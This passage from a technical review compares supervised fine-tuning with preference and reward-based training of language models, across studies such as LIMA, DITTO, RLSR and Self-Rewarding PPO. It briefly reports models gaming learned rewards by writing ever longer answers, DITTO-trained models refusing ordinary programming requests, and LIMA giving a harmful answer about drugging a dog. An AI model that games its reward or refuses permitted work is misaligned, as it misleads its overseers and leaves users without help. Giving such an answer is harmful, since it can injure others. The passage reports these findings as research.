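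This helps to reconcile the two main experiments. Google's large gains on summaries came from a comparison with demonstrations that raters didn't like much, and even PaLM 2 XS could tell a better summary from a worse one there. GPT-4's feedback added much less when the baseline had already learned from GPT-4's answers. The gain depends on how far the demonstrations are from what the judge wants, and the labeller's size matters only if it affects that distance. The direct RLAIF result on helpful dialogue is harder to explain this way, because the policy improved even though the critic was the starting policy itself. Sharma and colleagues therefore go too far in describing a capability mismatch between teacher and critic as a necessary condition.

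### Learning from two weak answers

In the most direct later test, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) go further. They propose that the difference in quality between two answers can teach a model more than either answer could on its own, so neither answer needs to be strong.

A small formatting experiment illustrates the idea. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model writes an average of 5.9 bold section headers per answer. SFT on answers with three headers lowers this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that prefer three headers to two raises it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a header. DPO with the preference reversed lowers it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headers on both sides leaves it nearly unchanged at 6.1. No answer in the data had more than three headers, so the model learned the direction of the preference (more headers)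 and over-optimised, going far beyond the examples.

The larger experiment starts from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the original recipe, the preferred answers came from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them. Geng and colleagues instead used pairs of answers from two small models in the same family and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a critic. The results are averages over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

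| Preference data for DPO | Preferred model's own average | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

Training on answers from a model 11 points worse than the student still improved the student by 2 points. Training on answers from the best pair of weak models matched training on the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled that pair's answers, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of answer pairs, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, about the same as the size rule.

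Geng and colleagues also ran SFT on answers from each size of Qwen 2.5 up to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and it helped more as the teacher got stronger, which agrees with Sharma and colleagues. But DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model gained more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. Geng and colleagues caution that Tülu 3's SFT stage had already used human-written and GPT-4o answers, so further SFT may have had little left to add.

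The paper fully analyses one case in which the mathematics behind the hypothesis is simple. The task is to sort points into two classes, and the correct rule is a direction in a space with many dimensions. Each model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. For example, a student with α₀ = 0.8 sorts about 80% of points correctly, while two weaker models with α = 0.5 and 0.3 sort about 67% and 60% correctly.

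Copying the 0.5 model pulls the student towards a worse rule. Preferring the 0.5 model's labels to the 0.3 model's moves the student along the difference between their directions. That difference points partly towards the correct rule, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. It also contains the two models' mistakes, but in a space with many dimensions these are almost unrelated to the student's own mistakes, so they do little harm if training stops in time. For two models with cosines α₁ and α₂, the useful part of the signal is

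(α₁ − α₂) × (1 − α₀²)

which is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 here. For a student with α₀ = 0.95 it falls to about 0.02. A stronger starting model has less to gain from the same pair, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found for reward models.

In the bandit example, every action has its own separate score, so comparisons between poor actions provide no information about excellent ones. A language model shares its parameters across all answers, so training on a comparison between two weak answers can change how it rates answers that nobody sampled. The exact solution from the first section still applies, and the student only re-weights answers it could already give, but the best of them don't need to appear in its training data.

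A larger quality gap between preferred and rejected answers helps only up to a point. The team built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The student got worse when the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than anything the student writes, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

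### Strong teachers and critics since 2025

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* measures benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether people would notice a gain over a model trained with a strong teacher. Mistral's release notes for its small open models, *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), come closer to answering that question. SFT there already uses a strong teacher, the much larger Mistral Medium 3. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which carry more information than the teacher's text alone.

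A second stage applies an online form of DPO. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model estimates the probability that each is better, and the loss weights them by that probability. An answer stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. Mistral's team found that this matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or ordinary DPO on stored pairs. Preferences therefore still helped despite a strong teacher when the comparisons used the policy's own fresh answers. Sharma and colleagues used stored pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

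The same team also compared two teachers, both internal versions of Mistral Medium 3, one trained with SFT only and the other with preference training as well. Students of the preference-trained teacher were always substantially better, and they kept the advantage after their own preference training. So a student can get part of the gain from preference training by imitation alone. This also complicates what "SFT baseline" means in recent work, because a model trained only on demonstrations by GPT-4 or Mistral Medium has indirectly learned from the preference data used to train its teacher.

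A simple gap doesn't predict the order of critics either. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) describes training Google's Gemma 2 9B on preferences labelled by different critics. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 74.0% when Gemma labelled the pairs itself, 68.5% with GPT-4o-mini, 52.8% with the stronger GPT-4o and 41.4% with ArmoRM, a public reward model. Changing the model that judged the answers mattered more than changing the model that wrote them. These win rates aren't corrected for length and come from one base model, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

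Supervised training can also make current small models worse. In *CriPO* (2026), SFT lowered the average scores of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while reinforcement learning raised them by 4.2 and 6.6 points. The reward came from written grading criteria, not preference comparisons.

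## Spending a fixed annotation budget on demonstrations or preferences

OpenAI and Meta collected large numbers of comparisons without checking whether the same labour would have achieved more if spent on demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no preference data, and compared the result with models trained by RLHF.

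### LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations

Most of the demonstrations came from websites: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves in a uniform tone and took the last 50 from a public collection. They were testing their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

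Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts and could rate a pair as tied. In the last two columns, each tie counts as half a win.

| Opponent | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 63.5% | 73.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45.5% | 40% |
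| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 35% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 30.5% | 26.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which counts every tie as a win for LIMA. A critic objects to this in the forum post *MetaAI* and estimates LIMA's win rates without ties at 29% against GPT-4 and 54% against text-davinci-003, close to the figures above. With 300 prompts, LIMA's win rate against text-davinci-003 is less than two standard errors above 50%.

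These results can't show how much preference training adds, because the RLHF models were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's. Bard was built on Google's PaLM, Claude on a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, and text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 on OpenAI models. LIMA might beat text-davinci-003 and lose to GPT-4 because LLaMA 65B is a better starting point than the first's pretrained model and a worse one than the second's. Zhou and colleagues didn't train LIMA further on preferences and compare it with the original, which would have been more informative.

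Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca 65B shares its pretrained model, so this comparison best isolates the effect of the fine-tuning data. Alpaca 65B is also an SFT model, trained on all 52,000 machine-written Alpaca demonstrations, and LIMA beat it with 1,000 selected ones. This result helps in deciding which demonstrations to buy, but it is little evidence on whether to buy preference comparisons instead.

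Zhou and colleagues also varied the demonstrations for a 7B model, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not raise it further, and extra demonstrations had not clearly helped in AlpacaFarm either. Adding a few examples of a new kind did help. LIMA's data had no conversations, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in test chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

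Selecting examples by hand may matter less than it seems. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes a model trained on just the 1,000 longest examples in the Alpaca data. With GPT-4 rather than people as the judge, that model won 46.3% of its comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3%, although the two wrote answers of similar length (225 and 212 tokens).

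LIMA was weaker on safety, where earlier experiments often found the largest gains from preferences. Its training data included 13 refusals or partial refusals. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet, LIMA recommended Benadryl and gave dosing guidelines. As the forum critic points out, Zhou and colleagues didn't test the RLHF models on the same prompts.

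### One budget, five splits

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the missing control. They fixed the total number of annotated examples, counting a demonstration and a comparison as one example each, and gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of that budget to demonstrations. They trained each model with SFT and then DPO. The models were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Including some runs with KTO, a relative of DPO, they completed more than 1,000 training runs.

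There were four tasks:

- Summarising Reddit posts, using OpenAI's comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries against human-written ones.
- Helpfulness, using public data from NVIDIA. GPT-4o judged the answers against reference answers to Anthropic's test prompts.
- Following precise instructions, using data from Tülu 3 and scored by accuracy on a benchmark called IFEval.
- School maths, scored by accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K.

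Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that reward models barely beat chance with so few comparisons, though this may not apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model. With larger budgets, runs that spent more on comparisons did better, and a split of roughly three comparisons to one demonstration usually gave the best results. In maths, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

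On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT. The smaller set contained 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger one contained 15,000 and 5,000, so the extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 comparisons did not improve performance. Raghavendra and colleagues present this as the benefit of a good split, but it is at least as much about how quickly demonstrations stop helping.

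The way of counting annotations also favours comparisons a little. On the helpfulness task, a demonstration was the highest-rated answer to a prompt, and a comparison was the highest-rated answer paired with the lowest-rated one. Each comparison therefore contained a demonstration, but the two counted equally against the budget. In practice, the model usually writes both answers and a person only chooses between them, so the preferred answer may be much worse than one a person wrote carefully.

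### The cold-start problem

Spending nothing on demonstrations worked badly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. SFT on the raw pretrained model improved steadily with more data at every model size. DPO on the raw model did little or nothing for the smaller models on any task. It eventually improved the 8B model's summaries and instruction following, but helped only modestly in maths.

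The reference model is part of the explanation. DPO penalises a policy for moving away from this model, which is the one it starts from, and a raw Llama model often answers a maths problem with a single phrase and no working. A worked solution in the required format is very unlikely under that reference, so the penalty discourages the answers that would raise the score. Weakening the penalty helped a little.

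The preference pairs probably made it worse. For maths, both answers in each pair came from a Llama 8B model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and format. Most of the answers were presumably worked solutions, good or bad. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so such pairs contain almost no evidence that a worked solution is better than a bare guess. The researchers also set the DPO learning rate to a tenth of the SFT rate, which is sensible for small adjustments to a trained model but slow for teaching a new format. They did not count the initial 1,000 demonstrations in the budget, although even the runs with no budgeted demonstrations depended on them.

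A small amount of SFT fixed most of this. The researchers used 10,000 examples in total, of which 10%, 1% or none were demonstrations. Using less than 10% as demonstrations raised GSM8K performance by 15% to 20%. The benefit for instruction following was more gradual.

One test problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, one at $33 and the other at twice that. The correct answer is $104. The table shows how Llama 8B answered after different kinds of training, and its average answer length on 50 test problems.

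| Training on maths data | Mean length (characters) | Answer to the boots problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | $94, after subtracting the $5 instead of adding it |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 | No answer; it repeats one wrong line of working |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 | $104 |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. Comparisons alone taught the model to write rambling text that looked like worked steps. The 1,000 demonstrations taught it the format, and the comparisons could then correct its mistakes. This is one hand-picked problem, but the average lengths show the same pattern.

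### Price per example

Demonstrations and comparisons rarely cost the same. For the maths data, GPT-4o wrote demonstrations at $0.0023 each and labelled comparisons at $0.0011 each. At those prices, $10 buys about 4,300 demonstrations, or about 1,100 demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons if a quarter of the money goes to demonstrations. Human annotation costs hundreds of times more. Raghavendra and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1 per human-annotated example, and the AlpacaFarm team paid about $0.30 per comparison.

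They leave compute out of the budget because it is comparatively cheap. They assume that 10,000 examples take an hour on a GPU that costs $1.75 an hour, which works out to about $0.0002 per example, not the $0.00001 printed in the paper. This is negligible next to human labour but about a sixth of the price of a GPT-4o comparison, so a team buying only AI labels should probably count compute.

Raghavendra and colleagues then recalculated their results on maths and instruction following for other price ratios. The more expensive demonstrations are relative to comparisons, the stronger the case for buying comparisons. SFT alone remained better only when the budget was small or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. The second case does occur. OpenAI, for instance, paid nothing for the summaries written by Reddit users but paid labellers to make comparisons.

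### How exact the split has to be

Finding the best split for a large model by trial and error takes a lot of compute because each change means retraining. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked instead how many splits come close to the best one. They used the same four tasks and five splits on models of up to 14 billion parameters. In some runs they replaced DPO with GRPO, using automatic checks or reward scores.

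For 7B and 8B models on most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best score. That tolerance is wide, because if the best split gives 80% accuracy, a split that gives 72% still counts, and many of the gains from preference training are no bigger than that 8-point gap. For Llama models on helpfulness, an even split came within 5% of the best score only 20% of the time.

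They advise trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the middle of the range that works. In their tests, this gave a larger model a split within 5% of its best in 94.3% of cases. The trial runs on a 1B model cost about $2 of GPU time, the same as a single run on an 8B model.

Wang and colleagues also tested demonstrations that cost 1, 2, 5 and 10 times as much as comparisons. The range of good splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, plausibly because demonstrations stop helping early, so many different splits still include enough of them. The researchers left out the split with no demonstrations because it consistently did worse than the others, which supports the cold-start finding. When they measured the budget in GPU time instead, the range of good splits for the 1B model on maths shrank to a single split, because DPO takes two to three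 times as long as SFT.

Some of this tolerance may come from measures that are poor at detecting differences between splits. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by ROUGE, which had predicted labellers' preferences poorly in OpenAI's Reddit experiment. They scored helpfulness with a small reward model, and they suspect that Qwen 7B already scored so well on it that no split could improve it much.

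They also found results below 5,000 examples too noisy to analyse, with the ranking of the splits changing from one budget to the next, so the 1,000-example threshold in *Balancing the Budget* is a rough guide at best.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Demonstrations look far better value when all the data comes from one person. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write the way a particular user writes, from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, turns those examples into comparisons:

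1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the user's demonstrations.
2. Have the current model answer the same prompts several times each.
3. Treat every demonstration as better than every answer the model has written, and answers from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier versions.
4. Train with DPO on these pairs, then go back to step 2.

Annotators don't have to compare any answers. Pairing each of four demonstrations with ten of the current model's answers to the same prompt gives 40 new comparisons per round, and the model's older answers provide more.

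In a study with 16 people, each participant wrote four emails as demonstrations, usually by editing a GPT-4 draft and changing nearly half of it. They then compared emails from five systems without knowing which was which. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons with the other four systems, and SFT on the same demonstrations won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the demonstrations in its prompt and 46.9% with instructions the participants had written.

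To find out how many ordinary comparisons it would take to match DITTO with four demonstrations, one of the researchers acted as the user, wrote the demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of answers. When the instruction-tuned model wrote the pairs, DPO on all 500 did not bring it any closer to DITTO. When a version already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations wrote them, DPO still needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO. The test had one user, and each win rate came from 20 pairs of emails, so the error is around 10 points. The gap in effort is too large for that error to explain, since 500 comparisons take more than eight hours even at one minute each.

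This result is consistent with what Raghavendra and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction, because 500 comparisons is well inside the range where they also found SFT better. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration email shows the greeting, length, tone and sign-off. With a few hundred annotations, a demonstration is therefore more useful than a comparison. Comparisons become more useful once there are thousands of them and more demonstrations have stopped teaching the model anything new.

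Both cases have a cold-start problem. Choosing between two emails doesn't help much if neither sounds like the user, and comparing two worked solutions didn't teach a raw model to show its working. In both, a few demonstrations first got the model close to the right kind of output. Geng and colleagues' experiments fit this less well, because pairs of weak answers taught a stronger model a good deal. But that model had already been through extensive SFT, and the tasks had right answers that didn't depend on who was asking.

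DITTO also relies on a large annotation budget that its demonstration count leaves out, because Shaikh and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which already followed instructions. When they applied SFT to the base Mistral model instead, it won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO. They conclude that a handful of demonstrations can't teach both general instruction following and a personal style. The trained models also became so specialised that they often refused to write programs.

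DITTO is also a form of preference training, and it beat SFT on identical demonstrations. The experiment therefore suggests that people's time is better spent providing demonstrations than preferences, but that preference training makes better use of those demonstrations than SFT does. In a test on writing by ten authors, DITTO's win rate was 70.1% when the model wrote new answers for the comparisons after each round, and 57.3% when it wrote them all at the start.

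### Small models without a reward model

Raghavendra and colleagues chose DPO and KTO because neither needs a reward model, which makes the costs of the two stages easier to compare. DITTO also uses DPO, and all of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best split could differ in a pipeline like InstructGPT's, where the reward model also scored answers to prompts that nobody had annotated, so each ranking affected training on more prompts than it would under DPO. PPO also beat DPO in the larger comparisons described earlier. Both differences would shift the best split further towards preferences.

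Larger models might also favor spending more of the budget on preferences, since DPO on a raw model worked better at 8B than at 1B. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta used far more than the three comparisons per demonstration that worked best in *Balancing the Budget*, but Meta tested no other split. Wang and colleagues, whose GRPO runs come closest to testing a pipeline with a reward model, left tests on Llama 3 70B for later work.

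## Rewards learned without preference comparisons

DITTO beat SFT on the same demonstrations without any human comparisons between answers. A policy trained against a reward model differs from an SFT model in two ways. It learns from people's choices between answers, and it trains on its own answers, each of which is scored. Most of the experiments described so far changed both at once, so the gain could come from either. Several teams have trained models on their own scored answers without using human choices, building the score from demonstrations or from the model's own internals.

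Demonstrations carry some information about what people prefer. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) treat a demonstration as the writer's choice of one answer out of all possible answers. Developers can then fit a reward to demonstrations much as they fit one to comparisons. Zeng and colleagues also mention that this assumes the writer knew all the possible answers. The InstructGPT labeller who typed a one-line shopping list probably never compared it with a more detailed one, and might have preferred the detailed one after seeing it.

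### Telling demonstrations from the model's own answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They look for the reward whose best policy, under the usual KL penalty, makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. They prove that this amounts to a contest over one quantity:

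r(x, demonstration) − r(x, the model's own answer)

Training the reward model widens the gap between its scores for demonstrations and its scores for the policy's outputs, while training the policy narrows that gap. This resembles ordinary reward modelling, except that the demonstration is always labelled as the preferred response.

The full version needs a reward model as well as a policy. It beat SFT on a 1.4B Pythia model, but the experiment relied on preference data. The demonstrations came from the preferred answers in Anthropic's human comparisons, keeping only the 10,000 that a public reward model scored highest. The same reward model also scored the results.

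A version that needs less compute drops the reward model and applies a DPO-style loss to the same pairs, with fresh answers from the model at intervals. SPIN, an earlier method, is the case where the model writes its answers only once. Starting from a 7B model that had already been through SFT, the version without a reward model raised the average on six public benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, and two rounds of SPIN reached 61.02. On the 1.4B model, its best score was 37.69, compared with 37.27 for SFT. Both of its scores are the best of six resampling schedules, so the 0.42-point gain on the 1.4B model may be due to chance.

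In another test, they trained models only on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data and then checked held-out pairs. The models trained by reward learning gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while the SFT model did the reverse.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared SFT with reward-model training at a larger scale. They collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 chat prompts and used them to train open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The baseline was SFT on those answers. The alternative started with a short warm-up on the same answers. A reward model then learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above those of the model being trained (the student), while the student trained with GRPO to raise its own score.

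GPT-4o graded the results. A 7B Qwen model scored 48.7 at the start, 49.2 after SFT and 50.8 after training with the learned reward, while the teacher scored 51.7. Human judges compared the reward-trained students with the starting models and with the SFT students. In almost every comparison, the reward-trained student won more than half of the time and lost less than 30% of the time, a win rate above 60% if ties are split equally. The 14B SFT student shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the reward-trained student did but scored lower, so SFT seems to have taught it the teacher's wording more than its quality.

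When the researchers froze the reward model instead, as most preference-based pipelines do, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. When the reward model kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which student answers the reward model was trained against, and keeps old answers in the reward model's training data for stability.

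### Similarity to the demonstration

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, avoid training a reward model at all. Their method, reinforcement learning with supervised reward, uses the data that SFT would use:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. An embedding model turns each answer, and the demonstration, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
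4. GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, with a very small KL penalty.

SFT trains on the demonstration's exact wording, whereas this reward gives a good paraphrase close to the maximum score. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after training on 100,000 examples from one of two public collections, Tülu or Infinity. The small embedding model has 33 million parameters and the large one has 8 billion.

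| Pretrained model and data | SFT | RLSR, small embedder | RLSR, large embedder | SFT, then RLSR, large embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
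| Qwen 2.5 32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

The paper's main result is the 26.3% against 21.0% in the fourth row, which converts through log odds to a win rate of about 57% against SFT. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because the average answer shrank from 2,164 to 1,785 characters. But RLSR on its own lost to SFT in three of the twelve comparisons, so the paper's description of the improvement as consistent is too generous.

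Results on 18 standard benchmarks are also mixed. With the small embedder, RLSR beat SFT on 12 of them for Llama with the Tülu dataset and 16 with Infinity. It won on 14 for Qwen 7B with either dataset. For Qwen 32B, it won on 13 with Tülu but only 9, or half, with Infinity. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result on Qwen 32B, the largest model, to the small embedder, and switching to the large embedder raised the number of wins to 15 with Tülu and 12 with Infinity.

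Many of these wins come from SFT making the model worse. On the school maths test GSM8K, Qwen 7B scored 81.5% before fine-tuning, 73.5% after SFT on Tülu and 83.2% after RLSR. The team tuned RLSR's learning rate for each model family but used a single rate for SFT, and a lower SFT rate might have done less harm.

RLSR also barely improved Llama's ability to follow precise instructions. Training on Tülu raised its IFEval score from 18.0% to 20.6%, compared with 58.4% after SFT. The cold-start problem seems to be the cause again, and similarity of meaning may also be a poor measure of whether an answer has the requested format. Running SFT before RLSR beat SFT alone on AlpacaEval in all twelve comparisons.

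This reward can favor poor answers when most demonstrations are poor. In the toy case from the first section, nine demonstrations out of ten are poor. If the good and poor answers have a similarity of 0.5, the poor one gets an average reward of 0.95 and the good one 0.55, so training makes the good answer rarer, whereas training on preference comparisons would make it more common.

### The SFT model as its own reward

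Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, get a score from two models that every developer already has, the pretrained model and the SFT model:

reward = log( π_SFT(y | x) / π_pre(y | x) )

An answer scores highly if SFT made it much more likely. Putting this reward into the exact solution from the first section, with the KL penalty measured from the SFT model, gives

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · ( π_SFT(y | x) / π_pre(y | x) )^(1/β) / Z(x)

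so the method continues in whatever direction SFT moved the model. Suppose the pretrained model gives the good answer 2% of the time and SFT raises this to 10%. With β = 0.5, the new policy gives it about 77% of the time. No one has told the model that the answer is good, however. If SFT had raised a common mistake from 2% to 10%, the method would amplify the mistake just as much.

The team ran SFT on Tülu 2's 326,000 demonstrations, then PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, without using its preference labels. In a second setup, they added SFT on 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers written by GPT-4.

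| Model and SFT data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled, SFT to PPO | AlpacaEval, raw, SFT to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Tülu 2 | 9.0% to 12.5% | 4.6% to 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tülu 2 | 9.5% to 11.9% | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B, plus GPT-4 answers | 22.6% to 21.7% | 16.2% to 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, plus GPT-4 answers | 19.7% to 19.2% | 14.3% to 23.5% |

For Mistral on Tülu 2, the raw rates imply that the PPO model beats SFT 76% of the time, compared with 59% for the length-controlled rates. Much of the gain probably comes from longer answers. An early version gave the reward token by token, and answers grew without limit because almost every token received a positive reward. Giving the total reward at the end of the answer stopped the unlimited growth, but the total still tends to rise with length.

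After SFT on the 9,000 GPT-4 answers, the length-controlled gain disappeared. This SFT also raised AlpacaEval scores more than PPO had. PPO still helped elsewhere, raising Llama's GSM8K score from 47.3% to 53.2%.

Longer SFT did not produce a comparable gain. Training Mistral on the Tülu data for six epochs instead of two raised its controlled win rate by less than a point and cut its GSM8K score from 46.5% to 29.0%.

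The most relevant baseline here is Zhang and colleagues' PPO run with a public reward model trained on preferences. On IFEval, Llama scored 28.4% after SFT, 31.1% with the preference reward and 41.5% with the self-derived one. But the preference run had two rounds of PPO while the self-derived run had three, only one preference reward model was tested, and the paper gives no AlpacaEval score for it. IFEval also checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, which is not what preference reward models mainly learn.

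### Internal features as a reward

Some qualities, such as factual accuracy, are hard to judge from an answer alone. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, using rewards based on the model's own internal activations. A language model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model can't reliably state it if asked. A probe, which is a small classifier, can extract this information.

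The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro check Gemma's claims by web search, then trained probes to predict the verdicts. One pair of probes finds suspect claims as Gemma writes. Gemma then has to keep, correct or withdraw each one, and a second pair of probes scores the correction or withdrawal. These reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its score by changing its own activations. Other checks test whether the text is legible and specific.

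The team reports 58% fewer false claims when it draws 32 corrections and keeps the best. Much of the reduction needs no training, because putting any correction into the text makes Gemma more careful afterwards. The table gives the reduction relative to plain Gemma. I calculated the untrained and reinforcement learning rows, which use one draw per correction, from the paper's counts.

| Gemma 3 12B | Corrections placed in the text | Corrections kept separate |
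|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with probes | 31% | 6% |
| After SFT | 39% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 31% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved about a third of the training gain when the corrections went into the text, and less when they didn't. The SFT model made as many false claims as before when writing unaided, while the reinforcement learning model made 10% fewer.

Prasad and colleagues tested the SFT baseline less fully than their own method. They added it after readers asked for it and evaluated one random seed instead of three. They tried two learning rates, one of which often produced gibberish. The number of training steps implies about 176,000 examples, which matches the number of successful corrections and withdrawals in their data. If those were the training examples, the baseline resembled OpenAI's FeedME, with Gemma imitating its own best answers. During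 reinforcement learning, the probes scored nearly 12 million newly generated answers, which was affordable because they cost about a ninetieth of what Gemini would have.

Training with a poor reward led the policy to make more false claims in an earlier version of the project, which used Gemma's own written grades as the reward. Reducing false claims also doesn't necessarily make a model's answers win comparisons. When Gemini compared answers from the trained and original models, with no corrections in the text, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

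### What the preference comparisons still have to explain

Rewards built without new comparisons sometimes beat SFT by as much as preference training does. Under the log-odds conversion, which is rough for scores this low, the length-controlled AlpacaEval results imply that RLSR alone would beat SFT 41% to 69% of the time, and that Self-Rewarding PPO would do so 49% to 59% of the time. Human judges gave the reward-trained students of GPT-5-Chat win rates above 60% in almost every comparison, while Google's preference-trained policies won about 60% at equal length. This comparison is loose because the models, data and judges all differ. Still, a 60% win rate over SFT is no longer good evidence that the preference labels caused the gain, since some of it may come from practice that makes a model's better habits more consistent.

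Practice against a reward isn't enough on its own, though. In AlpacaFarm, human judges preferred PPO to SFT when people had labelled the training pairs, but saw no gain when the labels were simulated and noisy, so the gain depended on how informative the reward was. Preferences should matter most where the demonstrations are poor, because rewards learned from demonstrations favour whatever is typical of them.

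No experiment in this section establishes how much preference comparisons add beyond a reward learned from demonstrations. Doing so would require training two models from the same well-tuned SFT model, one with a preference reward model and one with a demonstration-based reward, using the same prompts and reinforcement learning algorithm and stopping at the same KL divergence. People would then judge both against the SFT model, with a correction for length. *Self-Rewarding PPO* comes closest but lacks the open-ended evaluation, and Wang and colleagues leave the comparison with a Bradley–Terry reward model to future work.

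## Open training recipes that report a score after each stage

Most developers now put a model through several kinds of training in a row, and a score for the finished model doesn't show what each kind contributed. A few release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage, so anyone can measure the change. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models use the information they hold, uses the OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families partly for this reason.

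### Three recipes

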